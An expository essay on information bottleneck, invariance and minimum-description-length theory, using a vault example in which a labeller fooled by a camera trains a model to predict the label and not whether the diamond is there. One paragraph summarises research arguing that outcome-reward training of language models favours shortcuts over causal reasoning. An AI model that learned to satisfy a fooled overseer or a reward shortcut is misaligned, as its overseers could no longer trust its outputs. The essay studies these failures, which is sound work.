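where n is the number of training examples. The first term, I(X;T|Y), is the information T keeps about the input beyond what it says about the label. Compression is one way to make the bound small, and they stress that it isn't a necessary one, since a network may generalise well for other reasons.

The bound concerns errors in predicting Y, the labeller's answer. In the vault example where the labeller watches the camera, I(X;T|Y) is zero for T = Y and 0.689 bits for T = W. T = Y has the better guarantee even though it does not track the diamond, because it will predict the labeller's future answers as well as past ones.

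### Language models and the bound

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) extends these measurements to large language models and reports that pre-training brings these models close to the bottleneck bound for predicting the text that follows. Its main example is OLMo2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from many stages of training.

They take X to be the text up to a given point and Y to be the text after it. Few long passages occur twice, so they label each position with only the nearest one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) on each side. To estimate entropy, they scale all activation vectors to the same length, compare each with 100 random directions, and convert the similarities into proportions that add up to 1. They average these proportions over all positions and use the entropy of the result as an estimate of H(T). Repeating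 the calculation for positions that share the same preceding tokens gives H(T|X), and subtracting this from H(T) gives I(X;T). Grouping positions by the tokens that come after them instead gives I(T;Y). The sample was 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text.

In the 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one, information about the input first rose and then fell, while the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) moved towards 1. A 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the bound. Across 47 models from several developers, the ratio for single tokens had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks.

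The bound in these plots is the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T). No representation can be above it, but Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit is generally lower, and they could not compute it for the vocabularies of large models. T can also be near the line without holding most of the information the text contains about its continuation, since a representation that keeps one useful bit and nothing else is on the line. On their normalised scale, the models held at most 0.15 about single tokens, while the available information was 0.7 for the largest vocabulary for which they could compute it.

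Rare sequences could also make the models look closer to the line than they are. If every sequence in the sample occurred only once, grouping positions by the preceding or by the following tokens would leave one position in each group. The two estimates would be identical, and the ratio would be 1 whatever the model had learned. Conklin and colleagues consider their four-token estimates noisy because they had too little data, and found that the shorter ones stabilized after about 5,000 passages. They suggest that the higher ratios for longer sequences reflect a pressure in pre-training to represent each token in its context. Some of the increase may be due to sparse data, which doesn't affect the single-token results in the same way.

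Even an exact measurement would compare T with text, because Y here is the next stretch of writing and W does not appear. T retains facts about the world to the extent that they help predict what people write. In the companion essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin calls a language model "a lossy compression of a biased sample of human language" and notes that later training on human preferences changes Y from the next token to the responses people prefer. Judged by the ratio, models that waste less information about text also tend to score higher on benchmarks of factual knowledge, but a correlation across finished models doesn't show whether compression is the reason.

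### Random errors in a finite sample

The ideal bottleneck is unaffected by random label errors, but only when the true label probabilities are known. In a training set where each input occurs once, the input determines its label, even when that label is wrong.

Suppose a sample has 1,000 photographs of the vault, half with the diamond and half without, and 20% of each group's labels have been flipped at random. If T is the true state of the diamond, it holds 1 bit about the photograph and 0.278 bits about the recorded label. If T is the recorded label, mistakes included, it still holds 1 bit about the photograph but a full bit about the label. Measured on the sample, the objective is 1 − 0.278β for the truth and 1 − β for the memorised labels, so memorising gives the lower, and so better, value at every positive β. Storing a wrong label in T takes no more bits than storing a right one. Memorising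 is harder for the encoder, which must pick out each mislabelled photograph, but the bottleneck doesn't penalise that difficulty.

Real networks don't always memorise. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels, learning began only at β = 3.25, although a network free to memorise every label could have started at β = 1. Their network evidently learned the digits instead, presumably because individual exceptions were harder to learn than the shared pattern.

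But memorisation is common enough to reduce accuracy. *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) collects results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network reached 86.8% accuracy when 20% of the labels were random, and 62.9% when 80% were. Even at 80%, the right class is the most common label for each kind of image, so with unlimited data the best classifier would be the same in both cases.

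Chen and colleagues argue that the standard bottleneck may not solve this problem, because it assumes that T depends on Y only through X. Labelling mistakes, they say, break this assumption, so T can fit the wrong labels even when I(X;T) is small. The assumption can fail during training, because the encoder's parameters already depend on the labels, but it holds for a new photograph, since the trained encoder has only the photograph to work with. The calculation with 1,000 photographs leads to the same conclusion even if the assumption holds. The theorem that Kawaguchi and colleagues published a year later also covers this case, since memorised labels increase its second term, the information the encoder carries about its training set.

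Chen and colleagues therefore drop I(X;T) and compress by masking. In the version called Nested Dropout, each training step keeps only the first k channels of the representation and sets the rest to zero. The value of k is random, with small values more likely. The first channels come to hold the most useful information, so later ones can be left out. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune two such networks together, each learning from the examples that the other fits most easily, since those are more likely to have correct labels. On ANIMAL-10N, a collection of animal photographs with naturally occurring label errors, the combination reached 84.5% accuracy, against 83.4% for the best earlier method. On a similar collection of clothing photographs, it reached 75.0%, about the same as the best method.

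The noisy labels don't determine the amount of masking. Chen and colleagues tune it on a separate set of examples with clean labels, and say that they rely on this set to remove the noise. The clean labels are in effect a second supervision signal that follows W more closely than the noisy labels do. This works if someone can check a few cases properly. If the labeller at the camera also wrote the "clean" labels for the vault, the thief's picture would be marked "safe" in both sets, and tuning would not reveal the error.

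## Causal features against shortcuts under the bottleneck

Even when every label is correct, a network may predict the labels from the wrong feature, as with the water birds that mostly appear against water. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) start from a similar case, in which a network learned to tell cows from camels by the green pasture behind the cows. They prove for linear models that a bottleneck penalty can be enough to make the model ignore the pasture if the pasture adds nothing about the label once the model has the animal's shape. If the pasture does add something, the penalty alone fails, and the model also needs data from several sources.

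### Fully and partially informative features

Ahuja and colleagues assume the data come from several training environments, such as cameras at different locations. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a shortcut feature's relation varies. Invariant features are usually, but not always, causes of the label.

An invariant feature F is fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond F, so that I(X;Y|F) = 0. It is partially informative if the rest of the input still helps. When people label clear photographs by looking at the animal, its shape is fully informative. If a photograph is blurred and they rely on the pasture instead, the shape is only partially informative, because the pasture adds information about their label. Ahuja and colleagues think that invariant features are fully informative in most datasets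 with human labels.

The optimal T depends on the input only through p(y|x), so this distinction determines what T contains. If F is fully informative, p(y|x) is a function of F alone, and T contains no information about the shortcut beyond what F implies. If F is only partially informative, p(y|x) also varies with the shortcut, and a sufficient T has to keep that variation.

### A shortcut that copies the causal bit

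In their simplest example, the input is two bits. The invariant bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is equal to it. The shortcut bit copies the invariant bit most of the time, say 90%. The candidates for T compare as follows:

| Representation | Cost in bits, I(X;T) | Bits about the label, I(T;Y) | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut bit | 1 | 0.531 | 10% |
| Invariant bit | 1 | 1 | 0% |
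| Both bits | 1.469 | 1 | 0% |

The invariant bit takes as much information to encode as the shortcut but provides more information about the label, so it scores better at every positive β. Keeping both requires encoding another 0.469 bits without improving prediction, so the bottleneck drops the shortcut. The same solution, T = Y, failed to track whether the diamond was in the vault, but it recovers the truth here because the label is always right.

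Ordinary training provides no such reason to drop the shortcut. Any linear classifier that gives the invariant bit more weight than the shortcut makes no errors, however many training environments there are. Suppose the invariant bit has weight 1, the shortcut has weight 0.5, and the classifier outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least 0.75. It is right for all four combinations of the two bits, so it stays right even if the correlation between them reverses. But if the shortcut later takes a value not seen in training, such as 2, the sum can reach 1 when the invariant bit is 0, and the classifier is wrong. Dropping the shortcut protects against this kind of change, such as a background colour that appeared in no training photograph.

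In this example, gradient descent eventually reduces the shortcut's weight relative to the invariant bit's to zero, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that by the time training with a penalty on the output's variance has reduced this ratio to 0.1%, the ratio is still at least 9% without the penalty.

The bottleneck favors the invariant bit less strongly as the shortcut becomes more reliable. If the shortcut is wrong with probability δ, the two scores differ by βh(δ), where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. The difference is 0.469β when the shortcut is wrong 10% of the time but only 0.081β when it is wrong 1% of the time. A solution that uses only the shortcut can therefore be close to the optimum.

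*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves the same about a related objective in nearly the same two-bit model. The objective rewards representations that spread out over the whole dataset but stay compact within each class. An encoder that uses only the shortcut can come arbitrarily close to the best possible value. If the shortcut is wrong 1% of the time in training and the correlation then reverses, the classifier's error rises from 1% to 99%. The exact optimum still avoids this failure, provided every combination of the two bits occurs in training.

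Their result leaves open which solution gradient descent finds, but an experiment with bird photographs suggests that it can find a bad one. In the training set, 95% of the birds had the expected background. On birds with the opposite background, the network was right 46.8% of the time overall and 10.9% of the time for water birds on land.

### A shortcut that copies the label's mistakes

Now suppose the label is 1 when two causal bits differ and 0 when they agree, except that a random 25% of the labels are wrong. The causal bits are then only partially informative about the label. The shortcut copies the label, including its errors, 90% of the time. A treatment record could be such a shortcut, since it follows the diagnosis the doctor wrote down, whether or not that diagnosis was right.

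Together, the two causal bits provide 0.189 bits of information about the label, while the shortcut provides 0.531. Ahuja and colleagues write that the bottleneck "would bar using" the causal bits because the pair has a higher entropy than the shortcut, 2 bits against 1. But T doesn't have to store the pair. It can store whether the two bits differ, which takes 1 bit and keeps all 0.189 bits about the label. The causal feature and the shortcut then take the same space, and the objective favors the shortcut because it predicts the label better. The entropy argument does apply if the penalty is on an early layer, before the network has combined the two bits.

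A larger β doesn't remove the shortcut. Each of the four combinations of the causal feature and the shortcut has a different label probability, so the minimal sufficient representation keeps both. It retains 1.881 bits about the input and provides 0.601 bits about the label. Compared with keeping the shortcut alone, this adds 0.881 bits about the input but only 0.070 bits about the label, which improves the objective only when β is above about 12.6.

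Even then, the best guess always follows the shortcut, because when the two features disagree, the label agrees with the shortcut 75% of the time. T contains the causal feature, but that feature affects only the prediction's confidence. If the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses, these guesses are wrong 90% of the time, whereas guesses from the causal feature would still be wrong only 25% of the time.

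### What the invariance constraint adds

Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019), which accepts a representation only if a single predictor on top of it is optimal in every training environment. Suppose the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. When the shortcut is 1, the best predictor gives the label 1 a probability of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so no single predictor is best in both. With the causal feature, that probability is 0.75 in both, so the method accepts the causal feature. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classifies compression as a generic constraint on a representation and invariance as a causal one, which fits this example.

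The constraint has to apply to predicted probabilities. If training only counts right and wrong answers, copying the shortcut is the best rule in both environments, so it satisfies the constraint. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem when they required the same linear coding of the representation to be optimal in every environment. An encoder that uses only the shortcut meets this requirement, because their objective has the same value whether the shortcut matches the label 99% of the time or 1%. Mutual information has the same symmetry, so the friend who always calls the coin wrongly provides as much information as one who always calls it correctly.

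Invariance isn't enough in the first example either. The label there always equals the invariant bit, so a predictor that also gives the shortcut some weight can be optimal in every environment. A constant representation also satisfies the invariance condition.

The combined method deals with these cases by choosing the lowest-entropy representation among those that satisfy the invariance constraint and keep the average error below a threshold. Ahuja and colleagues describe a case that needs both the constraint and the entropy penalty. The label is a noisy copy of one causal bit. One shortcut copies the causal bit, and another copies the noisy label at a rate that varies between environments. The invariance constraint excludes the shortcut that copies the label. The entropy penalty then removes the shortcut that copies the causal bit, because including it raises the entropy without improving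 the prediction.

### The theorem

Theorem 4 in the paper extends these examples to linear models with many features. For classification with fully informative features, it assumes the following:

- The label depends on which side of a flat boundary the invariant features fall. It then flips with a probability q below one half, independently of all the features and at the same rate in every environment.
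- The input is an invertible linear mixture of the invariant and shortcut features.
- In training, the invariant features stay within a bounded range and leave a gap around the boundary, so they are strictly separable.
- The invariant features take no values in testing that they did not take in training. This is the support overlap assumption. The shortcut may take new values.
- In training, the shortcut is a linear function of the invariant features plus bounded, independent noise that averages zero.

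When the error threshold is set at q, every optimal solution under the bottleneck ignores the shortcut and has an error of q in every environment, with or without the invariance constraint. The optimal solutions for ordinary training and for invariance alone include classifiers that rely on the shortcut, though training might still find a better one.

The proof is short. Let T be the classifier's score, a·F + b·S, where F stands for the invariant features and S for the shortcut. Since S = A·F + noise, the score is

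T = (a + bA)·F + b·noise.

The classifier's score must be on the right side of the boundary whether the noise is positive or negative, so it stays there without the noise. Independent noise always raises the entropy of a sum, so removing it lowers the penalty. The lowest-entropy solution therefore has b = 0. For instance, if F is +1 or −1 and S is F plus or minus 0.5, the score F + 0.5S has four equally likely values and an entropy of 2 bits. Without the noise, it has two values and an entropy of 1 bit, and the labels are the same.

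This argument works because the shortcut is a noisier version of the invariant features, and it would fail if the reverse were true.

The support of the invariant features must also overlap between training and test data. If the training data leave a gap in these features around the decision boundary, many boundaries fit equally well. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can then guarantee the lowest error on test points that these boundaries classify differently.

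The second part of the theorem concerns linear regression with partially informative features, where the shortcut is correlated with the noise in the label. If there are more than twice as many training environments as input dimensions, and the environments differ enough, invariance succeeds with or without the bottleneck, but the bottleneck alone fails. The entropy penalty isn't needed because the invariance constraint leaves only the causal predictor and one that always outputs zero, and the error threshold excludes the zero predictor.

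### What happened in the experiments

To train models, Ahuja and colleagues added two penalties to the prediction loss. One penalises variance, as a stand-in for entropy. The other, IRMv1, penalises the predictor for each environment in which slightly rescaling its output would reduce the loss.

The first experiments were small linear tests. One of them, Example 2, is an artificial version of the cow and camel problem with fully informative features, in which the background signal is a hundred times larger than the animal signal. With three training environments, the bottleneck alone reduced the error from 0.42 to 0.00, invariance alone gave 0.45, and the two combined gave 0.00. With six environments, the bottleneck alone gave 0.02, but the error of the combination rose to 0.43. The theorem guarantees that the combination's optimum is good, so training evidently didn't reach it.

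Example 3 has partially informative features. With three environments, every method, including the bottleneck alone, had an error of 0.48 or 0.49, close to guessing. With six environments, invariance alone reduced the error from 0.33 to 0.14, the bottleneck alone to 0.26, and the combination to 0.19. The results varied widely between runs.

The image experiments gave these accuracies, in per cent:

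| Dataset | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, fully informative | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, partially informative | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO with coloured backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

In the fully informative version of the coloured digits, the task is to name the digit. Each digit has its own colour, which it is given every time in one training environment and at least 90% of the time in the other. The test colours are random. The bottleneck improved accuracy by 11.5 points, as the theory would suggest, but a network trained on digits without this correlation reached 99.0%. The penalty therefore recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

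In the partially informative version, the task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. A random 25% of the labels are wrong, and the colour matches the resulting label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in testing. Test accuracy is 16.8% without the bottleneck and 50.2% with it, which is about chance for two classes. The network seems to have stopped relying on colour without learning the digits.

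Even the invariance penalty succeeded in this version only when Ahuja and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties using data from the test environment, where the colours were reversed. When they used only training data, every method scored between about 16% and 19%. This is a serious limitation, because someone who already has examples of the shortcut failing knows much of what the method is supposed to discover.

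Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras. The bottleneck's advantage of 6.6 points on it is only suggestive, because the result comes from three runs on a single test location and the accuracy of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The COCO images come from a dataset by Ahmed and colleagues, in which objects appear on coloured backgrounds and the test colours are absent from training. The bottleneck gained 9 points there without any tuning. According to the theorem, it should help in this situation because the shortcut, background colour, takes new values in the test set.

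### When the shortcut is the cheaper feature

The main challenge to Theorem 4 is *Counterfactual Supervision-Based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2023), which keeps the theorem's other assumptions but changes the relation between shortcut and invariant features. If the shortcut alone separates the training labels and has lower entropy than the invariant features in every environment, the bottleneck fails with or without the invariance constraint.

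In one example, the invariant feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and the label records whether it is positive. The shortcut is −1 or +1 in one training environment and −0.5 or +0.5 in the other, always with the sign that matches the label. Both features predict the label perfectly in training. The invariant feature has an entropy of 2.58 bits and the shortcut has 1 bit, so the penalty selects the shortcut. The shortcut also satisfies the invariance constraint, because the same rule predicts the label perfectly in both environments. When the shortcut's sign reverses in testing, every prediction is wrong.

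The objective favors the shortcut here because the penalty applies to a linear feature, which can't reduce six values to a sign. With the ideal bottleneck, T could store the sign of the invariant feature in 1 bit, and the two features would tie. The objective still wouldn't favor the invariant feature, because it doesn't depend on how an encoder treats inputs that never occur in training. On the inputs that do occur, the label and the signs of both features are the same bit.

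Deng and Jia also tested a case in which the invariant features have the higher entropy but are much further from the boundary, which makes them easy for ordinary training to use. Ordinary training had an error of 0.16 to 0.18, depending on the number of environments, and the bottleneck raised it to 0.50. They then ran the partially informative version of the coloured digits. Ordinary training and the bottleneck alone both scored 9.9%, almost exactly the score for guessing from the colour, while the combination scored 43.8%. Theorem 4 gives reason to expect the bottleneck alone to fail when features are partially informative, and the failure also agrees with Ahuja and colleagues' own results without test data.

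The proposed remedy uses a person's labels to identify shortcuts. The algorithm finds the features the network uses and builds two artificial inputs in which those features have opposite extreme values and the rest is unchanged. If the person gives both inputs the same label, the features are shortcuts, and the algorithm removes them and trains again. This raised accuracy on the coloured digits to 60.0%. The person's labels add information because they cover combinations missing from the training data, so the improvement comes from this new evidence and not from compression.

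### Later work on the penalties

Work from 2025 weakens the case for the practical method more than for the theorem. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit to shortcut features. *DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which invariance constraints, with or without the bottleneck, discard invariant features as well as spurious ones. It attributes this partly to a lack of diversity among training environments. These results make it hard to tell from a trained network's low entropy and small invariance penalty which features it kept.

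Simpler penalties have similar difficulties. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that penalising the absolute size of the weights can make a model rely more on the shortcut. If a causal feature and a shortcut are perfectly correlated, a model trained with this penalty may put all the weight on either one. Penalising the squares of the weights shrinks the shortcut's influence but can also suppress causal features.

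In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the bottleneck argument to language models trained with a reward for correct final answers. They assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the causal reasoning and that, once the shortcut is known, the causal reasoning adds nothing to predicting the reward in training. A representation based on the shortcut is then sufficient, and they conclude that training favours it. Most of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. They also call the bottleneck a "conceptual surrogate" for the actual training loss.

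By this argument, a correct answer key fails to select correct reasoning when a shortcut is fully informative about the reward. This did not happen in the two-bit example because the shortcut was wrong in 10% of cases. Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose rewarding the intermediate steps as well, since a shortcut to the final answer may not produce valid steps. In the terms used here, that changes Y so that the shortcut no longer predicts all of it.

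### When the labels don't come from the causal features

Theorem 4 assumes that the label comes from the invariant features and then flips at random, at the same rate for every input. It therefore covers random labelling errors but not systematic ones.

If the diamond is meant to be the causal feature, the labeller who watches the vault through a camera violates this assumption. The picture determines the label without noise, so the picture is the fully informative feature. The diamond is the shortcut in the theorem's terms, because it is related to the label only through the picture, and a thief's screen breaks that relation.

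Data from several vaults could make this worse. Suppose thieves use a screen in half of the thefts at one vault and in a tenth of the thefts at another. A theft is labelled "safe" with probability 0.5 at the first vault and 0.1 at the second, while a picture of a diamond is labelled "safe" every time at both. The invariance constraint would accept a T that records the picture and reject a T that records only whether the diamond is there. More vaults would not change this as long as the same trick fools the labeller at all of them.

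## When the shortest description is the true rule

Under the description-length objective, a sender transmits the rule only once, however many labels follow, but a wrong rule wastes bits on every label. With enough labels, those wasted bits outnumber any the wrong rule saved by being short.

The labeller who goes into the vault writes down the wrong answer 20% of the time, at random. A model that works out whether the diamond is there, and allows for these errors, needs 0.722 bits per label. A model that looks only at the camera picture needs 0.909 bits. Suppose the first model takes 300 bits to describe, because combining the other sensors is complicated, and the second takes 100. For 500 labels, the totals are 661 bits for the diamond model and 554 for the camera model, so the method selects the camera model. For 5,000 labels, the totals are 3,910 and 4,644, so the method selects the diamond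 model.

The difference of 0.187 bits per label is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) states that, in the long run, the distribution that generated the data gives the shortest average code, and any other distribution adds bits per symbol equal to its divergence from the true one.

### A consistency theorem

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, turned this argument into a theorem. Its main conditions are:

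- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, p.
- The candidates form a list, which may be infinite, and p is on it.
- Each candidate q has a finite description length L(q), which doesn't depend on the number of examples, and the descriptions form a code that a receiver can decode unambiguously.

As the number of examples grows, the candidate with the smallest total length is then p, with a probability that approaches 1.

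Even an infinite list of rivals does not prevent the true rule p from winning. A wrong candidate q beats p only if it gives the data a probability at least 2^(L(q) − L(p)) times as high as p does. When p generated the data, the chance of this is at most 2^(L(p) − L(q)), because the ratio of the two probabilities averages at most 1. Any one long rival is therefore unlikely to win. A decodable code also limits the number of rivals, since, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes, at most 2^k candidates can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. More precisely, the sum of 2^(−L(q)) over the whole list is at most 1, so the combined chance that any rival above some length wins is as small as we like if that length is large enough. Only finitely many shorter rivals remain, and each falls further behind p, on average, with every example.

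Barron and Cover also covered the case where p is not on the list but some candidates come close to it. For n examples, the quantity that bounds how fast the selected model approaches p is what Barron and Cover call the index of resolvability,

min over q of [L(q)/n + KL(p || q)].

The first term is the length of the description divided by the number of examples, n. The second is the penalty for a poor fit, which doesn't shrink as n grows. In the vault example, the bracket equals 300/n for the diamond model and 100/n + 0.187 for the camera model.

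The theorem recovers a distribution of labels, but it doesn't determine which internal variables the selected model uses to compute that distribution. A truthful T therefore has to follow from the label probabilities themselves, as it did under the bottleneck.

### The truth doesn't have to be simple

The conditions require p to have a finite description, but not a short one. A longer true rule takes more data to learn. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives a bound for labels without errors. If the true rule takes k bits, reaching an error rate of ε requires on the order of k/ε examples. For a 300-bit rule and an error rate of 1%, that is about 30,000 examples, up to a constant factor. The bound applies to new examples from the same source as the training data.

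Rissanen rejected the idea of a true state of nature, so he would not have wanted to rest the method on a theorem of this kind. Grünwald explains that Rissanen regarded noise as whatever the current model fails to compress, and that a better model might always find structure in some of it.

Grünwald uses an example to answer the objection that simple models are of little use in a complex world. The data follow the exponential function plus noise, for inputs between −1 and 1, and the candidate models are polynomials, none of which equals the exponential. The method still chooses higher degrees as the sample grows, and the chosen curves come arbitrarily close to the exponential. It prefers a low degree at first only because a small sample gives little information about a complicated curve.

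A second example from Grünwald compares Fechner's and Stevens' formulas for how bright a light of a given intensity looks. Each has two adjustable numbers. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens' formula was the wrong one, but it fitted better in 67% of the samples because it can fit more patterns. Later versions of description length include a penalty for this flexibility, so they choose Fechner's formula, the true one here, when the two fit equally well.

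### When no candidate is right

The exponential was a mild case, because some polynomials come arbitrarily close to it. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) constructs a problem in which no candidate comes close to the true distribution and the method never converges on the best candidate, however much data it is given.

Each candidate in their problem consists of a classifier and a single error rate for all inputs. In one version, 70% of the inputs are hard and the rest are easy. A good classifier is always right on easy inputs and wrong on two in seven hard inputs, for an error rate of 20%. The list also contains infinitely many bad classifiers. They are also always right on easy inputs, but each guesses independently on hard ones, so each has an error rate of 35%.

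In a sample of 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard. Each bad classifier has a 1 in 2^7,000 chance of getting all of those right, but among the first 2^7,000 or so on the list, one probably does. Naming that classifier takes about 7,000 bits, and it has no errors to encode. The good classifier takes few bits to name, but encoding its 2,000 errors takes about 7,200. The method therefore selects the lucky classifier, which is wrong on 35% of new inputs. With more data, the method selects a different lucky classifier but still not the good one, because both descriptions grow in proportion to the sample, at 0.70 bits per example for the lucky classifier and 0.72 for the good one.

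The good classifier loses because its code is wasteful. With only one error rate, the code has to treat errors as equally likely on easy and hard inputs. If a candidate could have a separate error rate for hard inputs, the good classifier's errors would take 0.60 bits per example to encode, and it would win. Grünwald and Langford discuss this repair, and some methods for learning decision trees already use it by estimating an error rate for each branch. But it makes the set of candidates much larger, which may require much more data.

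They also prove that a different way of weighing length against errors avoids the problem without enlarging the class. It selects the classifier with the smallest value of

error rate on the sample + √[(L ln 2 + ln n) / 2n],

where L is the length of the classifier's name in bits. For a large sample, the lucky classifier scores about 0.49 and the good one about 0.20. The failure therefore belongs to the standard sum of two code lengths, and other penalties on length can escape it.

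Grünwald and Langford agree that this exact problem is unlikely to arise in practice. It requires an infinite list and a code that gives distant candidates names almost as short as possible. If the names took twice as many bits, the lucky classifier would need 1.4 bits per example and lose. But the choice of code matters here even with unlimited data, whereas almost any code would eventually have worked if a true distribution had been on the list.

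A smaller example in the same paper shows that a shorter code can come with more mistakes. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are three instruments. On each trial, one instrument, chosen at random, shows the label, and the other two both show the result of the same coin toss. A model that uses only one instrument is wrong a third of the time and needs 0.918 bits per label. Averaging the predictions of three such models lowers this to 0.79 bits, but the average follows the majority, which is wrong half the time. The rule that the label is 1 when an odd number of instruments read 1 is never wrong, but it is not among the single-instrument models or their averages.

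### Small weights are not short descriptions

Applying description length to a neural network requires a code for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The two most common penalties on weights are L1, which adds up their absolute values, and L2, which adds up their squares. Both favor small weights, but this does not guarantee a short code, because a small number can take many digits to write down.

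*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) writes each weight as a fraction and encodes its sign, numerator and denominator. A weight of 1/10 takes 13 bits, while 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes 57 bits even though its L2 penalty is only one-twentieth as large. In principle, a network could store its entire training text in the digits of one tiny weight. The L1 and L2 penalties on that weight would be almost zero, much as a variance penalty is almost zero for a signal scaled down in a network without noise.

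Lan and colleagues tested the difference on the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network that reads a string symbol by symbol can predict where it ends only by counting. They built an LSTM, a standard type of network, by hand to do this, and it is correct for every n. They also trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings, including L1 and L2 regularization and early stopping. The best of these scored 77.3% on strings with n up to 1,500. It was trained on strings with n no higher than 21 and was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

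The two networks fitted the training data almost equally well, so the penalty determined which one scored better under each objective. The hand-built network uses weights of 127 to make its counter exact, so even at the weakest setting in the comparison, its L2 objective was about 37,200, compared with 42 for the trained network. But 127 takes only 19 bits to write down, and the description-length objective reversed the order, with 3,920 for the hand-built network and 5,880 for the trained one. Lan and colleagues compared only these networks and others close to them, so a network with a shorter description and worse performance could still exist.

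### Six formal languages

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended this comparison to six languages and ran an automated search for such networks. The first two languages were aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two counters. Dyck-1 consists of correctly matched parentheses, and Dyck-2 adds square brackets, so a network has to track which kind was opened last. The fifth language contains nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and the sixth is a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

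For each language, a grammar with fixed probabilities generated 500 training strings, and the networks had to predict the next symbol. Abudy and colleagues also had a network for each language that reproduces its grammar's probabilities. They built two by hand, for the sums and the English fragment, and took the others from earlier searches. These correct networks show that the true distribution is among the candidates, which matters for the theorem. Networks whose weights are fractions can also be put in a list, as the theorem requires. The older theory for continuous weights assumes that different weights always give different distributions, which *Compressibility Measures Complexity* points out is false for neural networks.

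The search used a genetic algorithm that started from random networks plus one copy of the correct one. It repeatedly made small random changes to units, connections and weights, and kept the networks that scored better on the objective, for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours. Each network's description included all its units, connections and weights. For the runs without a penalty, Abudy and colleagues capped the description at three times the length of the correct network's, because the networks could otherwise have grown indefinitely.

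They then measured how many bits each selected network needed for a test set of all strings up to a certain length, weighted by their true probabilities. The gaps from the theoretical optimum, in per cent, were:

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
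| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Networks trained to minimize description length came closest to the optimum on every language. The negative figure is possible because the test set is finite, and it doesn't mean the network is better than the grammar. The other objectives failed by overfitting. On Dyck-2, networks trained with them encoded the training strings in 5 to 6% fewer bits than the true grammar does, which is possible only by exploiting accidents in the sample.

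The toy English results show most clearly that the size of the weights is the wrong quantity to penalize. The absolute weights of the network that L1 selected add up to 15, against 49 for the correct network, but its description takes 1,215 bits, against 870. It also fits the training strings better, so L1 would rank it above the correct network at any strength. The evidence against L1 is weaker on Dyck-2. The network selected there has larger weights in total than the correct one and scores better only because of its fit, so an L1 penalty with a coefficient above about 13 would have ranked the correct network higher. Tuning that coefficient for each language would have made the comparison fairer. The settings list only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the results vary between runs.

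### The shortest network and the correct one

Abudy and colleagues conclude that description length selects perfect solutions over approximations. Their results support a weaker claim, because on two of the languages the search started with a correct network and ended with an incorrect one.

The lengths for Dyck-2, in bits, are:

| Network | Description | Training strings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
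| Correct network at the start | 579 | 2,122 | 2,701 |
| Selected when only weights could change | 490 | 2,122 | 2,612 |
| Selected when everything could change | 327 | 2,130 | 2,457 |

The middle row comes from a second experiment, in which the search could not add or remove units. It found a shorter way to write the correct network, with no loss of accuracy. When the search could also add and remove units, it found a network 163 bits shorter than that one, which needs about 9 more bits to encode the training strings. This network scores better on the objective, but its probabilities no longer match the grammar's, and its test score is 2% worse than the optimum.

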